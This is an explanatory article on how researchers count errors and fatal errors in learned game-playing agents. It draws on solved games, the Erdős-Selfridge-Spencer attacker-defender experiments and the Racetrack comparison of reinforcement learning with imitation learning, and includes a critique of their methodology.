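# Error rate and fatal errors in learned game-playing agents

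## What counts as an error and what makes one fatal

A learned game-playing agent is a program that chooses its moves by a rule learned in training, usually stored as the weights of a neural network. Researchers can grade an agent by having it play many games and counting the results or, in a game small enough for a computer to solve completely, by comparing every move with perfect play and counting the mistakes. The two methods can rank agents differently because only a few moves decide a game's outcome. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan et al., 2017) compared two networks on the same game, and the one that picked the correct move more often was the weaker player.

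### The guaranteed result

Most of this research uses board games such as chess, Go and Connect Four, in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, and one side's win is the other's loss. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in any such game, if it is finite, either one player can force a win or each can guarantee at least a draw. The same holds from any position, so every position has a guaranteed result, which is the win, draw or loss that the player to move gets if both sides play perfectly from there. Game theorists call this the game-theoretic value or minimax value.

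Working backward from finished games shows whether a position is a win, draw or loss for the player to move. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If no counters remain, the player to move has already lost. With one or two left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves the opponent with one or two, so three is a loss. Four and five are wins because the player can cut the pile to three, and six is a loss because either move leaves four or five. Retrograde analysis applies the same reasoning to any game. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, a draw if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise.

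Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, did this for standard Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced a table of 89.6 gigabytes. The first player wins by opening in the centre column.

An exact solver is a program, formula or table that gives the guaranteed result of every position it covers. The formula for the counter game is that multiples of three are losses. For chess, the solvers are endgame tablebases, which programmers fill in by working backward from checkmate, but they cover only positions with a handful of pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a tablebase for six pieces or fewer, and they put the storage for seven at more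 than a hundred terabytes. Ordinary chess engines can evaluate any position, but their evaluations aren't guaranteed to be correct, and an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result.

A game is weakly solved when there is a known strategy that guarantees the right result from the opening position, and strongly solved when the best move is known for every legal position. An agent that makes mistakes soon reaches positions that a weak solution doesn't cover, so grading all of its moves requires a strong solution, at least for the part of the game in question.

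With the guaranteed result in hand, perfect play fits in one line. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, writes v(s) for the value of position s to the player about to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and T(s, a) for the position that follows move a. A policy σ, meaning a rule that assigns a move to every position, is optimal when

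−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a win for the opponent is a loss for the player who just moved. A move can keep or lower a player's guaranteed result but cannot raise it, because v(s) is already the value of the best available move. An optimal policy never lowers it.

### How agents learn a policy

In supervised imitation, a researcher collects positions, labels each with the move an expert or a solver would make, and adjusts the network's weights so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The agent plays and earns a reward (say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and the training procedure makes the choices that led to good rewards more likely. The opponent is often a copy of the agent, which is called self-play.

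*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes two early backgammon programs by Gerald Tesauro. Neurogammon learned from positions that an expert had evaluated, and it reached an intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned from self-play and by 1992 was playing at the level of the human world championship. TD-Gammon also used hand-crafted heuristics, so the difference in strength can't be attributed to the training method alone.

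Many programs search before moving, exploring possible continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, also uses search in training. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes how this works. The network takes in a position and outputs a preference for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses both to explore continuations and counts how often it visits each move. Training then adjusts the network's preferences toward those counts and its estimate toward the game's actual result. The network's raw policy is the move it would choose from a single evaluation, without search. A raw policy can make mistakes that search would catch, so an error count means little unless the reader knows whether search was used.

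### Errors, harmless and fatal

An error is any move that differs from the reference move, which is the move, or set of moves, that a chosen optimal policy makes in the position. The error rate is the share of an agent's moves that are errors, over a stated set of positions. A fatal error worsens the player's guaranteed result, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss, while a harmless error leaves it unchanged. A position is critical if at least one legal move would be a fatal error.

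In the counter game, a pile of four is critical because taking one leaves the opponent with a losing pile of three, while taking two gives up the win. A pile of three is not critical because the player is already in a losing position and no move can make it worse.

Papers define errors differently. Raghu and colleagues call a move a "fatal mistake" when it turns a forced win into a forced loss, which covers every case in their game because it has no draws. Anderson and colleagues call any move that worsens the minimax value a "blunder", whether it turns a win into a draw or into a loss. They also exclude lost positions and positions where no legal move is a blunder. Their blunder rate therefore covers only critical positions and isn't comparable to an error rate over all moves.

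The choice of reference is a larger source of confusion. Won positions often offer several winning moves, some quicker than others. A slower winning move is an error if the reference is the shortest win, but not if only the result counts. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used gives a higher score to a faster win and to a slower loss, and they mark a move as correct only if it earns the best score available. In one game that they print move by move, an AlphaZero agent playing against itself makes 39 moves, and eight of them miss the best score. The printed scores show that five of the eight are fatal, beginning with the first disc, which turns a won game into a lost one. The other three are harmless because one only delays a win and two hasten a loss that was already certain. The game's error rate is therefore 21% against the strict reference and 13% if only the result counts.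 Böck's software contains both references. The big table stores only win, draw or loss, and a separate search finds the fastest win or the slowest loss.

Moves that are harmless one at a time can add up to a missed win. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from the rules, without any training, and tested one of them on the ending of king and queen against a lone king. Over all 144,508 positions and 3,000 simulated games, it never lost the queen unless forced to and never allowed an avoidable stalemate (a draw in which the side to move has no legal move). But it delivered checkmate in only 9.13% of the games. In the others, it moved without making progress until it reached the test's move limit. The companion network for king and rook made a more familiar error, giving the rook away for nothing in 58.5% of its games.

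The queen network's idle moves look harmless only because the solver doesn't account for the move limit. If the rules limit the number of moves, the position has to include how many have already been played, and at some point one more idle move turns the win into a draw.

The definitions also don't account for a fallible opponent. Anderson and colleagues describe two moves that both lead to a theoretical draw, one of which is far harder for the opponent to answer. Choosing the move that is easier to answer doesn't change the guaranteed result, but it may well lose the player half a point in practice. They mention this softer notion of a blunder and then set it aside. That is reasonable for a clean definition, but it means that two agents with no fatal errors could still score differently against imperfect opponents.

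### Exposure and the chance of a slip

An agent with a won game can lose the win only in a critical position. The risk therefore depends on its exposure e, which is how often its own play brings it into critical positions, and its conditional error f, which is the probability that it makes a fatal error once there. If e and f are constant and turns are independent, the agent keeps its win over n turns with probability (1 − ef)^n.

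Evidence from human chess shows why the factors need separate treatment. Anderson and colleagues compute each position's "blunder potential", the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. They compare players by Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead predicts an average score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3. Counting blunders without regard to position would therefore mix up the player's skill with the position's danger. The result also suggests that a yes-or-no label of "critical" is coarse, since two agents can have the same exposure but face very different degrees of danger.

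In a hypothetical example, two agents each start from a won position and have 20 turns to play, 20% of which are critical, and every error in a critical position is fatal.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all moves | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate in critical positions | 1% | 10% |
| Error rate elsewhere (implied) | 12.25% | 2.5% |
| Chance per turn of throwing away the win | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
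| Chance of keeping the win for 20 turns | 0.998^20, about 96% | 0.98^20, about 67% |

Agent A makes two and a half times as many errors as Agent B but is much safer, because nearly all of its errors come in positions where they don't change the result. The gap widens with game length. Over 60 turns, Agent A has about an 89% chance of keeping the win, compared with about 30% for Agent B.

Agent B could close the gap by learning to handle critical positions as well as Agent A does, or by keeping its 10% error rate there and steering the game so that only 2% of its turns are critical. Either change would lower its risk per turn to 0.002, and a researcher who saw only the final scores could not tell which had happened.

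Researchers have interpreted such figures in four ways. Raghu and colleagues attribute the gap in results to fatal errors, since an agent can make more mistakes and still win more if fewer of them cost it the game. A rival explanation is that the better agent does well because it seldom enters positions where a mistake would be fatal. On a stricter view, only correctness in every position counts, and Kong and colleagues accordingly distinguish superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which picks an optimal move in every legal position. Others care only about whole-game results. They can cite the Go example in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), where the network trained by reinforcement learning was worse at predicting expert moves but produced an engine more than 500 Elo points stronger.

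## The attacker-defender game: fewer errors but more fatal ones

The view that fatal errors explain the gap in results comes from an experiment by Raghu and colleagues. They picked their game because a short formula gives the right move in every position, so a program can mark each decision as right or wrong without looking ahead. The game belongs to a family called Erdős-Selfridge-Spencer games, after the mathematicians Paul Erdős and John Selfridge, who published on them in 1973, and Joel Spencer, who generalized them in 1994. The best strategy in these games comes from calculating what would happen on average if one player made every remaining choice at random.

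### The rules

The game starts with some pieces on a board whose levels are numbered from 0 to K. The attacker tries to get a piece to level K, and the defender tries to destroy every piece before that happens. On each turn, the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up one level.

*Games Mathematicians Play* (Spencer, 2007) presents the same game as a story about university politics. Each year a department chair sends the dean a list of people to promote. The dean either promotes everyone on the list and fires everyone else, or fires everyone on the list and promotes the rest. The dean wins if nobody ever gets tenure.

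There are no draws, and a game lasts at most K turns, because a piece that survives K turns has reached the top. A larger K therefore means a longer game, and a learning agent waits longer to find out whether it has won. The defender always has two options, so a coin flip would match the reference move at least half the time, and any accuracy figure for this game has to be compared with that baseline.

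### The potential and Spencer's theorem

Suppose the defender does flip a fair coin on every turn. Whatever the attacker does, each piece then has a one-in-two chance of surviving each turn. A piece on level l has K − l levels left to climb, so it reaches the top with probability 2^−(K−l). The potential of a position adds up these probabilities over all the pieces:

φ(S) = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K−i), summed over the levels i from 0 to K,

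where nᵢ is the number of pieces on level i. The potential is the number of pieces that would reach the top, on average, against a coin-flipping defender. Spencer's theorem is that the defender can force a win if φ is below 1, and the attacker can force a win if φ is 1 or more.

The theorem is easiest to see when all N pieces start on level 0. The potential is then N/2^K, so the defender wins exactly when there are fewer than 2^K pieces. With ten levels to climb, the defender can stop 1,023 pieces but not 1,024. The defender does this by destroying the larger set each turn, which removes at least half of the remaining pieces.

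When the pieces start on different levels, counting them isn't enough, and the defender's half of the theorem can be proved in two ways. One uses the coin flips directly. If the expected number of pieces reaching the top is below 1, some sequence of flips must end with none getting there, because if at least one piece always got there, the average would be at least 1. The attacker therefore has no strategy that always wins. One player must have a forced win in a finite game without draws, so the defender has one.

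That argument shows that a winning strategy exists but doesn't provide one. The other proof does. The defender destroys the set with the higher potential, A, and leaves the other set, B. The pieces in B then move up a level, which doubles their weights, so the new potential is 2φ(B). Since φ(B) is no larger than φ(A), the new potential is no higher than φ(A) + φ(B), the potential before the turn, which was below 1. A piece on level K would weigh 1, so no piece can get there if the potential always stays below 1.

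For the attacker's half, Spencer uses a splitting lemma. Whenever the potential is at least 1, the attacker can divide the pieces so that it stays at least 1 whichever set the defender destroys. Raghu and colleagues prove a version in which a program can compute the division quickly. The attacker adds pieces to one set, starting from the highest occupied level and working down, and stops when their total weight is exactly 0.5. The total cannot skip 0.5, because every weight is a power of one half and the pieces are added from heaviest to lightest. The remaining pieces also weigh at least 0.5, so whichever set survives doubles in weight to at least 1.

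One sum therefore gives the guaranteed result of any position, and one subtraction, φ(A) − φ(B), gives the defender's reference move. If the two potentials are equal, both choices are reference moves. The rule is linear (it multiplies each piece count by a fixed weight and adds the results), so even a neural network with no hidden layers could represent it perfectly. Learning the rule is harder than representing it. Raghu and colleagues trained such networks with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and two of the three did better with deeper networks, even though the optimal rule doesn't need the extra layers. There are also too many positions to memorize. The number with potential 1 grows roughly as 2 to a power between K²/4 and K²/2, which is between 2^100 and 2^200 for K = 20.

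### A harmless error and a fatal one

In a game with three levels to climb (K = 3), a piece weighs 0.125 on level 0, 0.25 on level 1, 0.5 on level 2 and 1 on level 3. With two pieces on level 1 and one on level 0, the potential is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the defender can force a win.

Suppose the attacker groups one level-1 piece with the level-0 piece (0.375) and leaves the other level-1 piece alone (0.25). The reference move is to destroy the pair. The single piece then climbs to level 2, and the potential is 0.5. On the next turn the attacker can only offer that piece against an empty set. The defender must destroy the piece, and if it does, the game is over.

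If the defender destroys the single piece instead, the pair climbs to levels 2 and 1, and the potential rises to 0.75. This error is harmless because the defender can still force a win. However, the attacker can now offer the level-2 piece (0.5) against the level-1 piece (0.25). The defender must destroy the level-2 piece, and when the other piece climbs to level 2, the defender must destroy that too. The defender therefore faces two critical turns instead of one. A defender that errs on 10% of critical turns would lose 10% of games after the correct first move and 19% after the harmless error.

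Destroying the level-1 piece is the fatal choice from 0.75, because the level-2 piece then reaches the top at once. A fatal choice can also lose the game a turn later. Three pieces on level 1 have the same potential of 0.75, and the attacker can again split them into 0.5 and 0.25, with two pieces in one group and one in the other. If the defender destroys the single piece, the other two climb to level 2 and the potential rises to 1. The attacker then separates those two, and the defender can destroy only one, so the other reaches the top.

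Whether an error costs the game depends on where the two potentials lie relative to 0.5, since the surviving set doubles.

| Potentials of the split (A is the heavier set) | Guaranteed result after destroying A | Guaranteed result after destroying B | An error here is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.5 | Win | Win | Harmless |
| A at least 0.5, B below 0.5 | Win | Loss | Fatal |
| Both at least 0.5 | Loss | Loss | Harmless, as the game is already lost |

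An accuracy score that compares every choice with the rule "destroy the heavier set" counts all errors equally. An attacker trying to keep the potential up will divide the pieces as evenly as it can, and if the potential is below 1, a perfectly even split puts both sets under 0.5. So in many of the game's hardest comparisons, the choice doesn't affect the guaranteed result. With K = 20, a piece on level 0 weighs about one millionth, and choosing the wrong set when the two differ by only that much still counts as a full error.

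Harmless errors still use up the defender's margin by raising the potential. Before the turn, the potential is φ(A) + φ(B). Destroying A leaves 2φ(B), and destroying B leaves 2φ(A). If A has the higher potential, correctly destroying A lowers the total by φ(A) − φ(B), and mistakenly destroying B raises it by the same amount. An error therefore raises the potential very little when the two sets are nearly tied. A series of errors on lopsided splits can push the potential close to 1, even if each is harmless when the defender makes it.

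A high potential also makes critical turns harder, because the defender may have to tell apart two sets that are closer in potential. In a won game, a critical split has at least 0.5 on one side, which leaves at most φ − 0.5 on the other, so the two sets differ by at least 1 − φ. This minimum difference is 0.375 at a potential of 0.625, but only 0.01 at 0.99. Below 0.5, no split is critical. A careless move that leaves the game won can raise both the exposure to critical turns and the chance of a slip on one, so unlike in the simple formula (1 − ef)^n, the two are not independent.

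### Terminal and fatal mistakes

Raghu and colleagues define two kinds of serious mistake. In both, the defender destroys B even though A has the higher potential. The move is a terminal mistake if φ(A) > 0.5 and φ(B) < 0.5, and a fatal mistake if φ(A) ≥ 0.5 and φ(A) + φ(B) < 1.

The condition on the sum separates games that the defender was winning before the attacker's last split from games that the attacker was winning until that split. For example, with K = 3 and two pieces on level 2, the potential is 1 and the attacker can win by putting the pieces in different sets. If the attacker puts both in the same set, the defender can win immediately by destroying that set. A defender that destroys the empty set instead makes a terminal mistake but not a fatal one, because the defender was already losing before the attacker's error.

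This makes the paper's "fatal mistake" narrower than a fatal error in the general sense. The defender moves after the split has been made. If the defender can win from that split, giving up the win is a fatal error, however the chance to win arose. The paper's "terminal mistake" is closer to this general sense.

The definitions of fatal and terminal mistakes also disagree when φ(A) is exactly 0.5 and φ(B) is smaller. Destroying B then leaves a potential of exactly 1, which is a loss. The fatal definition includes this case and the terminal definition excludes it, although every fatal mistake should also be terminal. Both fatal choices in the K = 3 examples are affected, since each has a potential of 0.5 on one side and 0.25 on the other. Potentials of exactly 0.5 are common because one piece a step from the top has that weight, so anyone recomputing the counts should use "at least 0.5" in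 both definitions. This inconsistency may have affected the published counts, depending on how the code handled potentials of exactly 0.5.

### The experiment

In the paper's baseline experiments, a defender learned by playing against an attacker that mostly played optimally and occasionally used a weaker strategy for variety. The starting potential and K set the difficulty. A potential close to 1 leaves little room for error, and a large K means fewer rewards per move. All three algorithms did noticeably worse at the harder settings.

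For the comparison with supervised imitation, Raghu and colleagues trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved all the observations it saw during training. Each observation is a split, which the network receives as the number of pieces on each level of A and of B. They then trained a new network with the same architecture to classify the optimal action for each saved observation, using the formula for the labels. Finally, they had both networks play the game and compared them at different values of K.

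The supervised network chose the optimal action more often, but the network trained by reinforcement learning earned a higher average reward, and its lead grew with K. Raghu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning network made more mistakes overall but fewer fatal ones. They plot these results without giving numbers in the text, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

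The design rules out bad labels and a difference in network size as explanations for the supervised network's losses. The labels came from a proven formula, whereas in the similar comparison for Go they were human moves, whose flaws might explain the losses. The supervised network also saw the right answer to every split, while the reinforcement learning network had to infer the answers from wins and losses. It is surprising that the better-informed network lost more games.

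The network that made more errors also lost less often, so fatal mistakes must be part of the explanation. It is harder to say whether we learn anything more from counting them.

### Fatal mistakes and lost games are nearly the same count

If a defender starts with a potential below 1 and loses, it must have let the potential rise to at least 1 on some turn. That is a fatal mistake by definition, so every lost game contains at least one. If the attacker plays perfectly from then on, the potential never drops below 1 again, so the defender cannot make another fatal mistake. The average number of fatal mistakes per game then equals the share of games lost. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an average reward of 0.6 means the defender lost 20% of its games and made 0.2 fatal mistakes per game.

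The defender settings in the paper include starting potentials of 0.95 and 0.99, and its attackers play optimally most of the time. Under these conditions, finding that one agent made fewer fatal mistakes is almost the same as finding that it won more games. The two are less closely linked when the attacker sometimes errs, because a defender can then lose a winning position, regain it and lose it again. Counting mistakes per move instead of per game also makes the result depend on game length. Even with these differences, the count is not independent evidence of why the agent won more.

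The agent with the higher error rate had the better record. The experiment could have turned out otherwise, and the result shows that accuracy on individual moves is a poor guide to strength in this game. But neither the total number of fatal mistakes nor the final score separates how often an agent faces positions where a mistake would be fatal from how often it errs in those positions.

The K = 3 game shows how the numbers can be misleading. Three hypothetical defenders start from the position with potential 0.625 and face the splits described above. Either choice keeps the win on the first turn, but every later turn is critical.

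| Defender | Errors on the first turn | Errors on each critical turn | Error rate over all moves | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Never | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Q | Always | 10% | 41% | 19% |
| R | Always | 2% | 35% | 4% |

R has seven times P's error rate but loses less than half as many games, which is the pattern that Raghu and colleagues found. R loses fewer games here because it handles critical turns better. P and Q are equally good on critical turns, but Q makes almost twice as many fatal mistakes because its error on the first turn leads to an extra critical turn. Q's higher number of fatal mistakes therefore doesn't mean that it is worse at recognizing danger.

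The published comparison may have the same problem. Raghu and colleagues describe counting the correct move for each turn in the game, which suggests that they graded each agent on the positions that came up in its own games. If so, the two error rates cover different sets of positions, and the frequency of fatal mistakes depends both on how often an agent reaches positions where a mistake could be fatal and on how often it errs in them.

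It is hard to guess which agent faced more critical turns. The agent trained by reinforcement learning made more errors, and errors raise the potential, so it might have faced more critical turns and handled them well. Its real advantage on those turns would then be larger than the raw counts suggest. But an error raises the potential only by the difference between the two sets. If the agent's many errors were near-ties and the supervised network's fewer errors were lopsided, the supervised network would have faced more critical turns, which could explain most of its higher count of fatal mistakes. Counting each agent's critical turns would largely settle the question, and the formula makes them easy to count.

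### What a fairer comparison would need

Even if reinforcement learning did produce a lower error rate on critical turns, the experiment would not show which feature of the training was responsible. The two networks differed both in what training rewarded and in the source of their training positions. Supervised training weighted all labels equally and used positions that another agent had reached during its own training.

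One missing control is a supervised network whose labels are weighted by how serious a mistake would be. It would train on the same saved observations, but errors on critical splits would count far more than errors on near-ties. The weights are easy to compute, since the formula gives both the difference φ(A) − φ(B) and whether each value is above or below 0.5. If this network won as often as the one trained by reinforcement learning, the problem would be that the original supervised training treats all errors alike, and supervised imitation with exact labels would need only a better scoring rule.

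Another missing control is to have the supervised network play games, label the positions it reaches with the formula, and train it on those as well. After an error, the original supervised network could reach positions that were rare in the saved observations, and its accuracy on the saved data would not indicate how well it handled them. If training on its own games closed the gap, that mismatch would be the main cause. The reasons to expect either effect apply well beyond this game, but here an experimenter could test both with perfect labels.

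The two changes could also be combined, and they might well interact. A network that weights critical splits heavily still needs to be trained on the critical splits that its own play leads to.

Raghu and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. No independent replication of the comparison appears to have been published since, though a less visible one may exist. Replication matters here because results in the paper's baseline experiments, which used three random seeds per setting, varied considerably with the algorithm and the difficulty. The comparison is some evidence that the reversal can happen, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is or how reliably it appears.

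### Unfamiliar attackers

A defender that had learned the potential would beat every attacker from any position with a potential below 1, but the defenders trained by reinforcement learning did not. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an optimal attacker, at a starting potential of 0.95 and with K set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, then tested them against a "disjoint support" attacker, which keeps all the pieces of a level in the same set. The defenders did worse against this attacker, although in theory it is easier to beat.

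Every loss from a won position involves a fatal mistake, so the same networks must have made more of them per game against the new attacker. An agent's rate of fatal mistakes therefore depends on its opponent, and the paper's comparison of the two training methods also depends on which opponent was used.

The way the potential changes may explain this. An attacker that can't break up a level has fewer ways to divide the pieces evenly, so its splits will often be more lopsided. The potential falls by the difference between the two sets if the defender chooses correctly and rises by the same amount if it chooses wrongly. Any error this defender makes on a lopsided split therefore does a lot of damage, and its errors may not be the small misjudgments that did little damage against even splits.

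There is some evidence that such errors occur. Raghu and colleagues checked whether a defender's confidence in its choice followed the difference in potential between the two sets. It did over a wide range, which suggests that the network had learned something related to the potential. But the relation also held when the network was wrong. Some of its errors were confident choices on splits with a large difference, so it did not err only on close calls.

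A defender trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the hand-written disjoint support attacker than one trained only against the optimal attacker, although it had not faced the disjoint support attacker in training. A learning attacker presumably exposes the defender to a wider range of splits, including ones that a perfect attacker would never offer.

Other changes in conditions also hurt performance. In tests at a starting potential of 0.99, defenders trained on easier games did worse than those trained on harder ones. Defenders trained with a large K did worse when tested with a smaller K, and the drop grew with the size of the change, even though a piece one step from the top weighs 0.5 for any K. Defenders trained on a narrow set of similar starting positions did significantly worse on other starting positions. Switching from a small K to a large K during training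 helped at low potentials, but at high potentials the later training interfered with the earlier training.

These results support the stricter view that only correctness in every position counts. An agent can win more than a rival in its training conditions because its errors there are less often fatal, and then meet an opponent that exploits the errors that are. But the tests covered only defenders trained by reinforcement learning, and the supervised network might have done no better. Its higher accuracy came from the same saved observations, so there is little reason to assume it had learned the potential either.

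### The empty set

The simplest test in the paper puts a single piece in one set and nothing in the other. The defender should destroy the set with the piece, and this choice requires no arithmetic. Raghu and colleagues ran the test with the piece on each level in turn. The trained defender preferred to destroy the empty set for some levels, and for a larger proportion of them as K grew.

This is damning evidence against a claim that the network understood the game, but it is less directly relevant to lost games. A lone piece that survives moves up one level, so the error is fatal only if the piece was already on level K − 1. On any lower level, the defender can still destroy it later. With K = 20, a defender could get the answer wrong for a lone piece on every level from 0 to 18 without making a fatal error, provided it destroyed the piece on level 19.

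Correct play in the K = 3 example ends with this situation, a piece one step from the top against nothing, and a defender that got it wrong would lose. Training on results therefore pushes the defender strongly toward the right answer at level K − 1 and much less strongly at lower levels. If reinforcement learning specifically removes fatal errors, the failures should be concentrated on the lower levels. The proportion that the paper plots weights every level equally, so it cannot confirm this. A breakdown by level would be an easy test of the first view, and it wouldn't depend on which positions each agent reaches.

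## The Racetrack experiment: staying away from dangerous positions

The attacker-defender game results could not show whether an agent lost because it reached dangerous positions often or because it played them badly. The second view of the gap is that reinforcement learning wins because the agent learns to avoid positions where an error would be fatal. Once in such a position, it may be no better than its rivals at choosing moves. The main evidence comes from a driving game called Racetrack. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) compared agents trained by the two methods on this game.

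### The game

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a start line on a grid and must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. A position consists of the car's square and its velocity, which is the number of squares it moves horizontally and vertically per turn. On every turn the driver changes each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible accelerations. The car then moves in a straight line at the new velocity. If that line hits a wall or leaves the map, the car crashes and the driver loses.

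The road is wet, so the chosen acceleration has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the car's velocity unchanged. Gros and colleagues also ran races on a dry road, where every acceleration works.

Racetrack has no opponent, but the earlier definitions still apply on a dry road. A position is lost if every sequence of accelerations ends in a crash, and an action is fatal if it makes a crash unavoidable. The reference move is an acceleration that begins a shortest route to the goal. A slower action that isn't fatal is a harmless error, which Gros and colleagues call a "secure" action.

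A crash can become unavoidable several turns before it happens. Braking reduces a car's speed by one each turn, so a car moving at four squares per turn covers at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more squares before it stops. With six free squares ahead, it can still stop if it brakes every turn, starting now. With only five, it will crash on the third turn even if it brakes every turn.

### Training the drivers

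Gros and colleagues used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, as the expert for the imitation agents. They built six data sets of about 100,000 entries each. Three contain positions with random squares and velocities. In the first, each position is labelled with one optimal acceleration; in the second, with all optimal accelerations; and the third includes only positions with a single optimal acceleration. The other three data sets contain every position along shortest routes to the goal. The routes begin at rest on the start line in one set, at rest on a random square in another, and on a random square at a random velocity in the last.

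Passive imitation trains a network on one of these fixed sets, which may contain few of the positions that the network's own mistakes lead to. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a procedure meant to fix this. It starts with a network trained on a fixed set and then repeats four steps:

1. The current network drives.
2. The expert labels every position the network reaches with the acceleration it should have chosen.
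3. The new positions and labels join the training set.
4. A new network trains on the enlarged set.

Gros and colleagues ran 20 rounds in which the learner did all the driving, adding 100,000 labelled positions. The attacker-defender experiment lacked this control.

The reinforcement learning agent learned by deep Q-learning, without labels. Its network estimates the total reward to expect from each of the nine accelerations, and the car usually takes the one with the highest estimate. During training it picks at random instead, every time at first and then less and less often. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash, and 0 for every other turn. Each turn of delay multiplies the eventual reward by 0.99, so a quick win is worth slightly more than a slow one.

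All the networks had 15 inputs (the position, the velocity, and distances to the walls and the goal), two hidden layers of 64 units and nine outputs. The amount of experience is harder to compare, because passive imitation had 100,000 labelled positions and DAgger had twice that, while the reinforcement learning agent could play up to 100,000 whole races. On the other hand, Gros and colleagues show the best agent for each method, chosen from 120 networks for each form of imitation but only eight for reinforcement learning.

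### More fatal choices, fewer crashes

The paper presents its results as charts, and Gros's master's thesis, *Tracking the Race* (2021), gives the percentages. Each agent drove 10,000 races per setting, and all agents started from the same positions.

| Start | Road | Reinforcement learning won | DAgger won | Passive imitation won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | Dry | 100% | 100% | 100% |
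| Start line, at rest | Wet | 99.3% | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Random square, at rest | Dry | 100% | 92.4% | 57.1% |
| Random square, at rest | Wet | 99.3% | 76.7% | 47.8% |
| Random square and velocity | Dry | 65.1% | 60.0% | 43.0% |
| Random square and velocity | Wet | 60.1% | 45.0% | 33.8% |

Every race these agents didn't win ended in a crash. Simple linear classifiers trained on the same labels mostly did even worse, although one did better than the passive neural network when starting from the start line on a wet road, winning 51.2% of races.

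The last two rows include cars that were already heading for a wall too fast to stop. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) later separated such unavoidable failures from avoidable ones, because a policy isn't to blame for a failure it could not have avoided. At most 35% of the dry starts at random velocity were unwinnable, since reinforcement learning won the rest.

Reinforcement learning was also the slowest method, taking more turns on average to reach the goal than even the linear classifiers. Each agent's average covers only the races it finished, so it excludes any long routes on which the agent crashed. But in an illustrated race from the start line, which every agent finished, the reinforcement learning agent's route was still the furthest from the shortest path.

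Gros and colleagues then graded single choices on a dry road.

| Setting | Agent | Optimal | Secure | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | Reinforcement learning | 77.90% | 18.55% | 3.55% |
| | DAgger | 92.60% | 2.10% | 5.30% |
| | Passive imitation | 98.85% | 1.05% | 0.10% |
| Random square, at rest | Reinforcement learning | 70.60% | 28.05% | 1.35% |
| | DAgger | 84.90% | 9.25% | 5.85% |
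| | Passive imitation | 95.65% | 3.70% | 0.65% |
| Random square and velocity | Reinforcement learning | 67.85% | 26.20% | 5.95% |
| | DAgger | 84.95% | 6.95% | 8.10% |
| | Passive imitation | 95.30% | 3.30% | 1.40% |

In the setting with random squares at rest, reinforcement learning had almost seven times the error rate of passive imitation but lost no races, while passive imitation lost 43% of them. The attacker-defender game produced a similar reversal, but only for the overall error rate. In Racetrack, it also occurred for fatal errors. DAgger chose a fatal action nine times as often as passive imitation but lost less than a fifth as many races.

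One sentence in the thesis says that passive imitation chose fatal actions very often. The chart beside it and the text of the 2020 paper both show the opposite, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

### Which positions the action test covered

The paper gives little detail about where the graded choices came from, mentioning only "different positions and velocities" and the same starting conditions as the dry races. The chart's axis runs to 2,000 and every percentage is a multiple of 0.05, which is consistent with 2,000 decisions per agent in each setting. If so, for random squares at rest, passive imitation made 13 fatal decisions and reinforcement learning made 27, which is fairly weak evidence of a difference. The differences are clearer in the other two settings, at 2 against 71 and 28 against 119.

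These decisions can't all have come from the races in the first table. One fatal action is enough to lose a dry race, and the reinforcement learning agent lost none of its dry races from rest, yet it chose fatal actions in the matching tests. Either the test included positions that the agent doesn't reach when it drives from those starts, or Gros and colleagues tested a different saved version of the network. DAgger shows the same mismatch from the start line, so the choice of positions is the more likely explanation.

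The number of fatal errors each agent made in its own driving equals the number of races it lost. Reinforcement learning won every dry race from a random square at rest, so all 10,000 starts were winnable. Once a car is lost it stays lost, because there is no opponent whose mistake could make the race winnable again, so each lost race contains exactly one fatal error. Passive imitation made about 0.43 fatal errors per race, DAgger 0.08 and reinforcement learning none.

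Raghu and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning makes fewer fatal errors holds in Racetrack when each agent is graded on its own races, but not on the positions in the action test, where passive imitation made the fewest. An agent that is poor at spotting fatal moves can still rarely play one if it rarely reaches positions where one is possible.

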